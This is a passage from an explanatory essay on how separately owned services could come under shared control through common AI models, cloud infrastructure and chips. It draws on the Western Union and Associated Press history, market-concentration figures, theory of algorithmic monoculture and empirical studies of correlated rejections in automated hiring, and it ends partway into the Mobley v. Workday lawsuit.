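# How separate online platforms could come under one control layer through shared AI models, data and infrastructure

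## What would a unified control layer be?

A unified control layer is a component that many separately owned services share, whose rules one actor can change for all of them, and which the services and their users have few ways to leave. The term reflects an old worry about private power over communication and trade. That worry has returned because competing and unrelated online services increasingly build on the same artificial intelligence (AI) models, databases and rented computers. A service here is anything the public deals with directly, such as a platform, an app, an employer or a bank. A supplier is a company that provides a model, data or infrastructure to services.

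Suppose a caterer posts angrily about a local tax on a social network, asks a search service which permits she needs, applies for part-time work at a hotel, and takes card payments through an app. The four companies have different owners and terms, but they all use the same AI model. The social network uses it to check whether her post breaks the rules, the search service to write its answer, the hotel's recruitment software to rank her application, and the payments app to judge whether her sales look like fraud. If the supplier changes the model, all four companies may treat her differently the next day, even though none of them decided to.

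### How a service uses somebody else's model

The model in the caterer's day is a foundation model, a large AI model that a company trains once and others adapt for many uses. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well how a text continues. Further training shapes how the model responds to instructions and which requests it refuses. With the same weights, the model can grade a cover letter, translate a menu or summarise a tax code, so it can make sense for a hotel and a social network to buy the same model.

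Most services that use the leading commercial models don't have the models' weights. They call the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. Each request names the model, carries a secret key that identifies the paying customer, and contains instructions and the material to work on. The supplier's computers run the model and return a text or a number. The social network therefore sends the caterer's post to machines it neither owns nor can inspect, and gets back a score. The supplier can put a different model behind the same name, add its own instructions, refuse some kinds of request or cancel the key. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its maker's continuing permission, and the maker cannot alter or disable copies that people have already downloaded.

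The cheapest way for a service to adapt a supplier's model is to write instructions that are sent with every request. The service can also attach its own documents, so that a hotel's assistant, for example, can draw on the staff handbook. Or it can pay for fine-tuning, which is further training on its own examples that shifts the weights somewhat towards the behaviour it wants. All these methods start from the supplier's model, so tendencies from the supplier's training may survive, and the service will not notice any it never tests for.

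The social network in the example uses the model as a moderation classifier, which scores posts so that a service can remove, demote or allow them. Suppose the network removes anything that scores above 0.80 for harassment, and the caterer's post stays up because it scores 0.78. The supplier then releases an update that gives the same post a score of 0.83, and the post comes down. The network has not changed its rule, and its staff could honestly say so.

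The search service offers an AI assistant, which uses a foundation model to answer questions in its own words. An AI agent also acts for the user, for example by buying, booking or sending messages. The model produces a request to use a tool, such as a booking form, and the software around it carries out the request and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is finished. An assistant affects what the caterer reads about permits, while an agent that books caterers for other people affects whether she gets the work.

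### Three conditions

The definition has three parts, and a case has to meet all of them.

A unified control layer requires a shared component, meaning a model, dataset or piece of infrastructure that several separately owned services depend on. This distinguishes it from the power of one very large platform. Klonick's draft law article *Big Speech* describes the power that a handful of giant platforms, such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, have over public speech. Users of those platforms know whose rules they are under, whereas a control layer sits beneath services that look independent.

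Some actor must also be able to change the component for everyone who uses it. The actor may be the supplier, one of its executives, a government that can give the supplier orders, or an intruder. A lever is the means of making the change, such as training, instructions or an access rule. The actor must have this ability but need not have used it. A lever has less effect on a service that can freeze the version it uses or overrule the result.

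A unified control layer also requires that services and users have few exit options, meaning substitutes they could move to, taking into account the time and cost of moving. Suppliers' market shares are only partial evidence of this. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several models may be on offer and still run on the same cloud provider or depend on the same chip maker. Leaving is also expensive for a customer who has fitted its data, security procedures and staff skills to one company's products. Marciniak sees the greatest risk to human rights where a service is important to social or economic life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed. The last two conditions concern accountability, so a supplier that published every rule change and heard every appeal would still be running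 a control layer, though a much less dangerous one.

All three conditions come in degrees, and a layer might cover five small apps or most of an economy. The far extreme is power concentration, in which a small group becomes able to secure the outcomes it wants over the resistance of others. A control layer could be one route there, but it is much more modest and could exist without power concentration.

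### Dependence, convergence and control

Separate platforms can use the same AI model, behave the same way, or be under one party's control, and any one of these can be true without the other two. People who worry about shared AI often infer common behavior from a shared model, and then common control from common behavior.

Dependence means that services use the same supplier. For example, a games studio and a chain of dentists might both download the same open-weight model, the studio to draft dialogue and the dentists to sort appointment requests. The two services would behave in unrelated ways, and the model's maker could not control either of them.

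Convergence means that services behave alike. Two banks that have each built a lending model from their own customers' records may well turn down the same applicant because both models give weight to missed payments. The two refusals don't come from a common supplier, and nobody could reverse both with one instruction.

An actor controls a set of services if it can make them behave as it wishes. Suppose a law allows a minister to order any broadcaster to drop any programme, but no minister has used it yet. The stations own their equipment and contradict each other every night. Comparing their output or reading their equipment contracts would not reveal the minister's control, because it comes from the law.

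Contracts and technical records show dependence, and comparing outcomes shows convergence. Control is harder to detect because it may leave no evidence until someone uses it, which is why the best historical example is still partly disputed.

### Western Union and the Associated Press

In the 1870s, according to the legal scholar Tim Wu's *The Master Switch* (2010), Western Union owned the only nationwide telegraph network in the United States, and the Associated Press, an association that gathered news for its member newspapers, was the only source of quick national and European news. Newspapers with different owners and politics filled their columns with news from the same wire service.

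Lasar (2011), a journalist, sets out the terms of the alliance. In 1867 the AP got exclusive access to Western Union's lines and promised never to "encourage or support any opposition or competing Telegraph Company". Papers that took AP news agreed to take no other, and a new paper could join only if the existing members in its region supported it. Kovarik (2023), in *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*, adds that the AP paid far lower rates than any competitor could have got. In 1874 a US Senate inquiry noted that Western Union had bound the AP to oppose rival telegraph companies and then cited the newspapers' silence as proof that nobody wanted a change.

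When the economist Henry George tried to start a paper in San Francisco in 1879, Lasar writes, the AP refused him a franchise. George went to Philadelphia to set up his own news company, but Western Union cut him off from the only telegraph cable to the West, and the venture collapsed. The episode meets all three conditions: newspapers relied on a shared component, companies could set its terms for every paper, and papers had no other way to get the news.

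The presidential election of November 1876 is more famous but less certain as a case. The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, won the popular vote by about 250,000. After months of dispute over the returns from several states, the Republican, Rutherford B. Hayes, won the Electoral College by a single vote. There is good evidence that the AP favoured Hayes. The historian Menahem Blondheim, in the 1994 book that Blevins summarises in *News Over the Wires*, found its coverage extremely biased beneath a show of objectivity. Wu writes that it left out scandals about Hayes and declined to run favourable stories about his rivals. Elizabeth Kolbert wrote in The New Yorker (2017) that Tilden's angry supporters called it the "Hayesociated Press".

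The more serious charge is that Western Union, which promised to keep all messages private, secretly gave Democratic telegrams to William Henry Smith, an AP manager and close friend of Hayes, who passed their contents to the Hayes side. Wu, Kolbert and Lasar all state this as fact, but they wrote more than 130 years later. The best-documented leak came through Congress instead. According to Haworth's *The Hayes-Tilden Disputed Election of 1876* (1906), Congress ordered the company in January 1877 to deliver the two parties' dispatches, more than 30,000 of them. Someone kept back about 750 from the Senate committee's set, and some of these reached the Republican *New York Tribune*. Its staff broke the ciphers and in October 1878 published messages in which Democratic agents negotiated to buy the votes of Florida and South Carolina. Democrats alleged that Western Union's president had let Republicans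 remove their own damaging telegrams. Haworth found no proof that such telegrams had existed. The company was supposed to have burned what Congress returned, so nobody can check now.

Accounts of election night also conflict. According to History News Network, which relies on Wu, Western Union leaked a telegram to the *New York Times* revealing that the Democrats were unsure of victory. HarpWeek instead says that the Democratic chairmen asked the paper for its count, and its editor concluded from the request that they were unsure.

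It is doubtful that any of this put Hayes in office. Wu suggests that Hayes might never have been president without the secret telegrams, but also calls the network "just one factor". In *On the So-Called Compromise of 1877* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2021), the historians Erik Alexander and Rachel Shelden dispute the premise that anyone stole the election from Tilden, because violence across the South had kept Black Republicans from voting for Hayes. Haworth also thought that Hayes would have won a fair vote in Florida and Louisiana. The contract and what happened to Henry George are much stronger evidence for a control layer in the 1870s.

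Sharing a news source did not necessarily make newspapers more slanted. Shaw (1967), in *News Bias and the Telegraph*, studied Wisconsin daily papers from 1852 to 1916 and linked their growing use of telegraph news to a sharp fall in biased campaign stories in the 1880s. This convergence was fairly benign, but the study covered only one state. A count of slanted stories would also probably miss stories that were never sent over the wire.

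The monopoly was never quite secure. Blondheim describes constant renegotiation with Western Union and splits inside the AP. In 1881, control changed hands when the financier Jay Gould drove down Western Union's share price and bought the company. But the monopoly was slow to end. Kovarik counts 96 bills and resolutions in Congress between 1870 and 1910. One would-be reformer, Gardiner Hubbard, funded experiments meant to undermine Western Union's patents, and these led to the telephone. Lasting rival news services did not appear until 1907 and 1909, and the AP did not have to open its membership on equal terms until after a Supreme Court decision in 1945.

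### What changes when the component writes and decides

Western Union carried messages written by other people. It could refuse, delay, overcharge for or read a message, but the sender and recipient could have discovered any alteration by comparing copies. The Associated Press wrote its own stories, but an editor in each town chose which ones to print, and anyone who read them in the paper could see their slant.

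A foundation model does work that in 1876 was divided among the telegraph, the reporter, the editor and the hiring clerk. When the caterer asks about permits, she has no original answer to check the reply against. Her neighbour may ask the same question and get different wording, so a slight bias across millions of answers looks like ordinary variation. When the hotel's software ranks her fortieth, she receives no text that she could dispute. Messages are also easier to read. The *Tribune* could not use its stolen telegrams until two men had worked out the ciphers, but a classifier that scores every post has to process every post.

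The newer arrangement is easier to resist in two ways. First, outsiders can ask a model the same question a thousand times and study the answers, which nobody could do with Western Union. Second, a service that has a dispute with its model supplier can often send its requests to another, whereas George had only one cable to the West. How much this helps depends on how many suppliers offer a different model and run it on different computers.

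## Why do independent companies end up with the same suppliers?

A hotel, a social network, a search service and a payments app can each choose the same AI model independently, for financial reasons. A common supplier is therefore poor evidence that anyone planned the arrangement, although companies that chose freely may still find it hard to leave.

### The cost of building and the cost of serving

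Training a foundation model costs the same whether ten customers use it or ten million. Suppose training costs $500 million, and running the model costs $10,000 a year for each business customer. A supplier with 10,000 customers can cover both costs within a year by charging each one $60,000. A supplier with an equally good model and 100 customers would have to charge $5.01 million, and a hotel that trained a model only for itself would have to pay the whole $500 million. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than several could. Machine learning has some characteristics of a natural monopoly, according to *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Yale Law & Policy Review.

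Real costs are less lopsided than this, because serving many users is expensive too. The article cites an early estimate that Microsoft might need more than 20,000 servers to offer ChatGPT to all users of its search engine, Bing, which would cost more than $4 billion at the article's figure of $200,000 per server. Each additional customer still adds very little cost, but a small rival needs a lot of money to grow, even if it gets a good model cheaply.

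Successful suppliers also benefit from a loop that Marciniak describes, in which computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue buys more computing power. Companies that can reserve scarce chips years ahead have a further advantage. All this explains why there are few suppliers, but not why there would be only one. Several rich companies have paid to train competing models.

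### Compliance, defaults and ownership

Legal compliance also has a fixed cost. A hotel chain that ranks applicants with software may need security checks, discrimination tests and documents for a regulator. A vendor can do much of this work once and give the results to every customer. However, Marciniak notes that an employer remains responsible for how it uses a system, even when the vendor's secrecy limits what the employer can inspect. Buying software may therefore reduce the cost of the paperwork while making the system harder to check. This doesn't clearly favour the very largest suppliers, since a medium-sized vendor with a few hundred customers could spread the same costs.

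Many companies get an AI model as part of an office suite, a phone system or a cloud contract (renting computers over the internet), without choosing the model itself. If a hotel's office software already includes an assistant, using it costs nothing extra, so a rival has to be better by enough to justify its full price. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes Gail Slater, former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI products through pricing, bundling or preferential access to computing power.

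The owner of a popular service can also keep rival assistants out. Meta blocked other companies' AI assistants from the programming interface of its messaging service WhatsApp. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026), Italy's competition authority intervened in December 2025, and on 9 June 2026 the European Commission issued an interim order requiring Meta to restore access. The Commission has yet to reach a full decision.

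BEREC (2024), the joint body of European telecoms regulators, described AI built into devices and services as a new gateway to the internet that could shape what people reach online. In October 2026 it published a draft report on the subject for consultation. According to the Greek trade outlet Infocom, BEREC found that companies that add AI to already dominant services strengthen their position through default settings, privileged integration, their own data and the difficulty of leaving.

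Investments link companies that look separate to a buyer. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and both Amazon and Google have stakes in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The model maker gets capital and access to scarce chips, while the investor gets a large customer for its data centres and, often, a model to offer its cloud customers. The research group Epoch AI reports that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Google also sells its own models, so it rents computing power to two of its main competitors. A hotel that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic changes its model supplier but may still be using the same company's computers.

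A minority stake does not normally let an investor dictate a model's answers. Owners of scarce computers have bargaining power even without a stake, but mostly over price and capacity.

### When both firms buy the better tool

The simplest reason companies share a supplier is that it has the best product. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing can have bad results even when the product is the best. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

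In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate than either firm's recruiters and gives every customer the same list. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available.

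In a simplified example with made-up numbers, one applicant in a large pool is a star and the rest are ordinary. A firm's recruiters rank the star first 60% of the time, and the algorithm ranks the star first 80% of the time. When the star isn't ranked first, they rank so low that the firm hires someone ordinary.

- If both firms use recruiters, both miss the star 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). One of them therefore hires the star 84% of the time, which gives each firm a 42% chance.
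- If both buy the algorithm, it finds the star 80% of the time and only one firm can make the hire, so each has a 40% chance.
- If only one firm buys it, that firm has an 80% chance when it picks first. When it picks second it needs the rival's recruiters to have missed, so its chance is 32% (0.8 × 0.4). Its average is 56%. The firm that kept its recruiters has a 60% chance when it picks first and 12% when it picks second (0.6 × 0.2), or 36% on average.

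| A firm's chance of hiring the star | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then has a 40% chance of hiring the star, down from the 42% it would have if both used their own recruiters, because the firms now share one list instead of having two independent chances to notice the star. Neither can fix this alone, since a firm that went back to its recruiters would see its chance drop to 36%.

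If recruiters have a 60% success rate, two firms both lose by sharing a hiring algorithm only when the algorithm's success rate is between 75% and 84%. Below 75%, a firm whose rival has bought the algorithm does better with its own recruiters, so the two firms use different methods. Above 84%, both firms do better by sharing the algorithm than by judging candidates separately.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general theorem has the same form. If two conditions hold, then however good the recruiters are, there is a better algorithm that both firms would adopt even though doing so leaves them worse off in total. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top name on a ranking must be better on average than the second name on it, which makes an independent ranking worth having. Second, a firm must do better when its competitor is a worse judge of applicants, because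 a worse judge leaves better people behind.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which lists with more pairs of applicants in the wrong order are less likely. They don't hold in every model. Under Plackett-Luce, another common model, sharing makes no difference. With 15 applicants and one particular pattern of errors, a firm can do better by using the same list as its competitor. The losses in the paper's worked cases are also small. In one case with three firms, each firm gets an average value of 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another with two firms, sharing lowers the total value of the people hired by about 4%.

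I find the theorem more useful for explaining why firms converge than for measuring harm. It shows that a whole market could settle on one vendor without bundling, lock-in or pressure. In the model, the vendor's list is as accurate as promised.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the loss. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) The total value of the people hired under the best possible combination of choices is at most twice the total under the worst equilibrium, meaning the worst combination in which no firm could do better by changing its own choice alone. The ratio of the two totals is called the price of anarchy, and the limit of 2 holds for any number of firms and any number of shared or private sources of advice. In the example above, the best combination is for one firm to buy the algorithm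 and the other to keep its recruiters. Together they then hire the star 92% of the time, against 80% at the equilibrium, a ratio of 1.15.

The proof works by taking the people firms hire in the best combination and checking whether, at the equilibrium, an earlier firm would already have hired them.

1. If the people already taken account for at least half of the total value, the equilibrium includes them, so it achieves at least half of the best total.
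2. Otherwise, more than half of the value comes from people who would still be free when the firm's turn came. By switching to the methods they use in the best combination, firms could expect at least that much between them. No firm gains by switching at an equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least half.

The bound assumes that every firm values a given applicant equally, that no applicant has a negative value, and that the rankings are "stochastically consistent". This last condition means that for any two applicants, with the rest of the list held fixed, the right order is at least as likely as the wrong one. Most standard models of ranking errors meet it, but a tool with a systematic bias against some applicants may not. If the right order is only guaranteed to be 80% as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises from 2 to about 2.56. If rankings can be wrong in any way,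 the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. In some of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, a bad hire has a negative value because it costs more than it brings in. The total can then go from positive to negative, so a ratio would be meaningless.

Kleinberg and colleagues call their answer rather reassuring. That seems fair for the average quality of hires, but a limit of 2 means a market could still lose up to half its potential value. They construct an artificial case that comes very close to that loss. Neither paper measures what happens to an applicant whom every firm rejects.

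### Chips and computers at the end of 2026

By late 2026, companies had much more choice of apps and models than of the chips and computers that run them. According to Infocom's account of the BEREC draft, companies still compete actively to develop foundation models, but a small number of large technology companies hold the main infrastructure and distribution channels.

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Five companies (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle) accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips in 2023–2025. Google also designs its own chips, which are the main alternative to Nvidia's. Because of them, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates.

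There are even fewer suppliers further back in the chain. The Yale article, whose figures date from the early years of ChatGPT, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC made Nvidia's chips and that only Samsung could make chips of similar quality. Both needed machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply.

Nvidia has also agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform where many developers download open-weight models. Bologa writes that the US Justice Department is inquiring into the deal. One concern is that Nvidia could tie those developers to its chips through CUDA, its proprietary software. Nvidia has pledged to keep the platform open to other companies' hardware.

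In the EU, the deal might not normally be reviewed. A merger normally needs approval only if at least two of the companies each have EU-wide turnover above €250 million, and Hugging Face has annual revenue of only $150 million. Revenue is a poor guide to the importance of a shared component, since a platform can matter to many developers and still earn little.

Three companies hold most of the world cloud market. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon had 28%, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to Statista figures in CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (2026). In Europe, Amazon has 30% and Microsoft 25%, TechRadar (2026) reports. The European Commission's September 2026 guidelines treat dominance as unlikely below a 40% share, which none of these companies reaches. But as Mayer Brown summarises them, they allow for dominance at lower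 shares where customers find it hard to switch or one company owns many linked products.

The European Commission used similar reasoning when it told Amazon and Microsoft on 25 June that it considered their cloud services "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large digital companies (European Commission, 2026, *Commission reaches preliminary position*). It took this view even though neither service met the law's numerical thresholds. Gatekeepers face limits on favouring their own products and must let customers move their data. Amazon replied that the European market was competitive, and Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google's growth. The final decision was still pending on 30 November.

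Ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though the estimate does not capture every owner. The companies that own the chips often don't use them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the leading model developers were not using most of that in May. A new model maker could in principle rent some of the rest, but usually only from one of the same five owners.

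### Models, assistants and apps

Researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech found that closed AI models, which customers can reach only through their makers or licensed partners, take about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), the text of a speech to a European Parliament event, reports these figures. If open models have the remaining 20% of usage and 4% of revenue, closed models earn about six times as much for the same amount of use. The speech attributes this to lock-in, but customers may also think closed models are better, and the two percentages don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show how the closed suppliers divide the market among themselves.

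Even rivals may share a model. Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into Bing while OpenAI was offering ChatGPT to the same public. According to the Brookings speech, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed the access points for the older GPT-3.5 model they depended on. This comes close to meeting the first two conditions for a control layer, since one supplier's decision affected many separate services at once. But the change imposed reprogramming costs, and it doesn't follow that OpenAI could have controlled how those services treated their users.

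Open-weight models make companies less dependent on the model maker, but they do much less to reduce dependence on chip and cloud suppliers. The Yale article points out that a company with a free model still needs chips and usually a cloud provider, whose owner may be selling a competing model.

The BEREC draft expresses more concern about assistants and search, which depend heavily on distribution. It finds signs that AI answers concentrate attention on relatively few sources. It also discusses the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI systems to outside tools and websites. A common format could help small companies enter the market and make it easier for users to switch assistants. But it could also give more influence to the companies that own the assistants people already use, because those assistants could then reach more services.

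Apps are the easiest layer to enter. In *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, examines how AI can lower the cost of starting a business and the size a company needs to be efficient. It finds that the effect on competition depends heavily on context, and lists risks from restricted access to data and models. A start-up that rents a model can compete with the hotel's recruitment software within months, without paying to train its own. As more start-ups do this, the hotel has more products to choose from, but more of them may depend on the same few model makers and cloud providers.

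## Do services that share a model make the same decisions about people?

Services that share a model or a vendor tend to reject the same people more often than chance would predict. The best field evidence comes from hiring, where one vendor screened applicants for 156 employers. It is harder to tell how much of the agreement the shared component causes, because employers that share no model or vendor also tend to like the same applicants. Whether the agreement does harm depends partly on whether people are applying for something scarce, such as a job, or something that isn't, such as a bank account.

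### Telling a pattern from bad luck

Systemic rejection means that every decision-maker a person approaches turns them down. Some people will be this unlucky even if no two employers have anything in common, so a count of them proves little by itself. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore compared the count with what chance would produce. Their measure of outcome homogenization is a ratio:

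outcome homogenization = (share of people whom every decision-maker rejects) ÷ (the decision-makers' rejection rates multiplied together)

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same three employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the decisions are independent, all three will reject 125 people (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If all three actually reject 260, the ratio of actual to expected is 260 ÷ 125, or about 2.1. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance, and a ratio below 1 means that employers tend to accept people whom others reject. If all three use the same list and cut-off, they reject the same 500 people and the ratio is 4.

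The ratio of people rejected by every employer to the number expected if decisions were independent means little without the rejection rates. If three employers each reject 90% of 1,000 applicants, independent decisions would leave 729 people rejected by all three. Identical decisions would leave 900, so the ratio cannot go above about 1.23, even when all three employers reject the same 90% of applicants.

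A high ratio doesn't prove that the employers share anything, either. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants suit this kind of work. Each employer uses its own staff, who reject 20% of the suitable applicants and 80% of the rest, so each still rejects half of everybody. All three reject 4 of the suitable applicants (500 × 0.2³) and 256 of the others (500 × 0.8³), which makes 260, the same number as before. Employers that decide separately can therefore produce a ratio of 2.1 by recognising the same weak applicants or by having the same prejudice.

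In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether systems built from the same parts fail the same people. On three datasets used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, usually more for individuals than for racial groups. To their surprise, sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. They adapted CLIP, a model for images, and RoBERTa, a model for text, in different ways. Outcomes were consistently more alike when they kept the shared model fixed and trained only a small final layer on top of it than when they fine-tuned the whole model, so the way a model was adapted mattered as well as the sharing. Both models are small by current standards, and the experiments did not cover adapting a model with written instructions, as many services now do.

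### One vendor and four million applications

The best field evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software to large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto the findings.

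Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 people already doing the job from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications did not score above 0.5. The company kept the game results for 330 days and reused them when the same person applied to another position, so employers with different models often judged an applicant on the same results.

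The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one employer. Anyone who applied to two employers using the same model got an identical score from both. Few people did, so the main result is about different models from the same vendor.

Of the people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. That rough calculation ignores differences between positions, so Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline. For an applicant to positions X, Y and Z, they calculated how often three random people, one applying to each, would all be rejected. The actual rate of systemic rejection was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. It fell as people applied more widely, but more slowly than would be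 expected by chance.

The 4% figure in the paper's abstract describes only about 21 people, out of the 522 who applied to exactly ten positions. The 10% figure is more reliable because 35,712 people applied to four positions. The data can't show whether the 84% of applicants who applied to only one position did better elsewhere.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used data from the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies in 2019–2021. The independence baseline fitted these data well. Among those with two applications, 58.2% got no reply from either company, against an expected 57.7%. Among those with four, 28.9% got no replies, against an expected 33.3%. The researchers conclude that excess systemic rejection may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening.

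That conclusion is stronger than the comparison allows. The economists made their invented applicants equally appealing, so there were no strong or weak applicants for independent employers to agree on. Real applicants to pymetrics's clients presumably differed in how well they suited the jobs. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicant quality, so they can't tell a vendor's quirks from correct judgements that many employers would have reached alone. The two datasets also differ in job level, countries covered and the share of applicants who succeeded.

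Software gives the same answer to the same input, so the researchers could test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. At their request, pymetrics ran the games of 1,000 random applicants through 495 models and got results for 939 people, each of whom got recommendations from at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models the person had actually faced. This left 145 models on average, from which they drew random sets. People had to face 25 models before the share with no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

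The study also found racial disparities. US regulators use a "four-fifths" rule, which flags a hiring process for adverse impact if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all its clients, pymetrics passed, recommending 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from White people, a ratio of 0.90. But the rule applies to individual jobs, and combined rates can hide disparities within them. For example, a vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses might have equal rates overall. The researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and against Asian applicants in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of all applications from Asian people. At the most successful group's rate,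 pymetrics would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

These figures cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who stated their race. They could justify an investigation but don't show that an employer broke the law. The gap appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. It is a separate finding from systemic rejection, since a single employer using its own software could produce it.

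The data end in 2022, and the models scored applicants on games, so the results may not carry over to software that reads CVs. The records also don't include what employers did after the recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues count "not recommended" as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read. That assumption is probably right for most large employers, but some clients used finer grades than yes and no. Earlier research on smaller searches found that recruiters shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18–31% of the time.

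Each client chose the employees whose gameplay trained its model, and the study contains no evidence that pymetrics steered clients towards an outcome it wanted. But 12 of the games were common to every position, so a change in how pymetrics scored them could have affected all 156 employers.

### Language models from different companies

Employers that use language models from different vendors to read CVs may still get similar answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On a second test, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42% against an expected 13%. Models from the same company had more mistakes in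 common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so an employer that switches to another leading model may still get many of the same mistakes.

They also had 20 models rate real CVs against job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But all the firms were filling the same job, and some of the applicants who got no interview were probably unsuited to it.

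*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) reported more reassuring results from experiments with 50 language models, six prediction tasks and four versions of the instructions. The models resembled each other, but systematic exclusion was rare, and changing the instructions alone made a single model's predictions vary. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because each firm in the hiring simulation rejects three quarters of its applicants, which makes it more likely that all of them reject the same person.

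The measured excess agreement between models depends on how often independent models would be expected to agree. Two models may both miss a question because it is hard, just as three employers may all reject a weak applicant. To allow for this, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two sets of test questions that Kim and colleagues had used. They applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. With this adjustment, the excess agreement shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

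The correction can also hide real similarity, because the method uses the models' own mistakes to estimate which questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed alike, since a mistake that all of them made looked like a hard question. Adding other companies' models made the similarity visible again. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence. In hiring, the choice of baseline is partly a moral one, because calling someone a weak applicant on the grounds that many models rejected them assumes that the models were right.

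Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, came closer to separating good judgement from common bias. They tested models from ten companies, using both the base model and the finished model produced by further training. Each model chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Ten models choosing at random would exclude about 1% of candidates. The base models excluded 5.6% and the finished models 17.3%.

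Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, which is what an employer wants from a better model, but the further training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. The finished models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 45, against 14.5% of those under 35. Most models slightly favoured Black and female candidates, so the groups that lose out differ from those in the pymetrics data. The candidates' profiles were much shorter than real CVs, and all ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so it is unclear how far the figures apply to the leading commercial models.

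### Mobley v. Workday

A US court is considering whether a hiring software supplier is responsible for rejections at many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, lost his job in IT around 2017. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he then sent more than 100 applications to companies that used Workday's software, and none succeeded. One rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. He sued Workday in federal court in California in February 2023.

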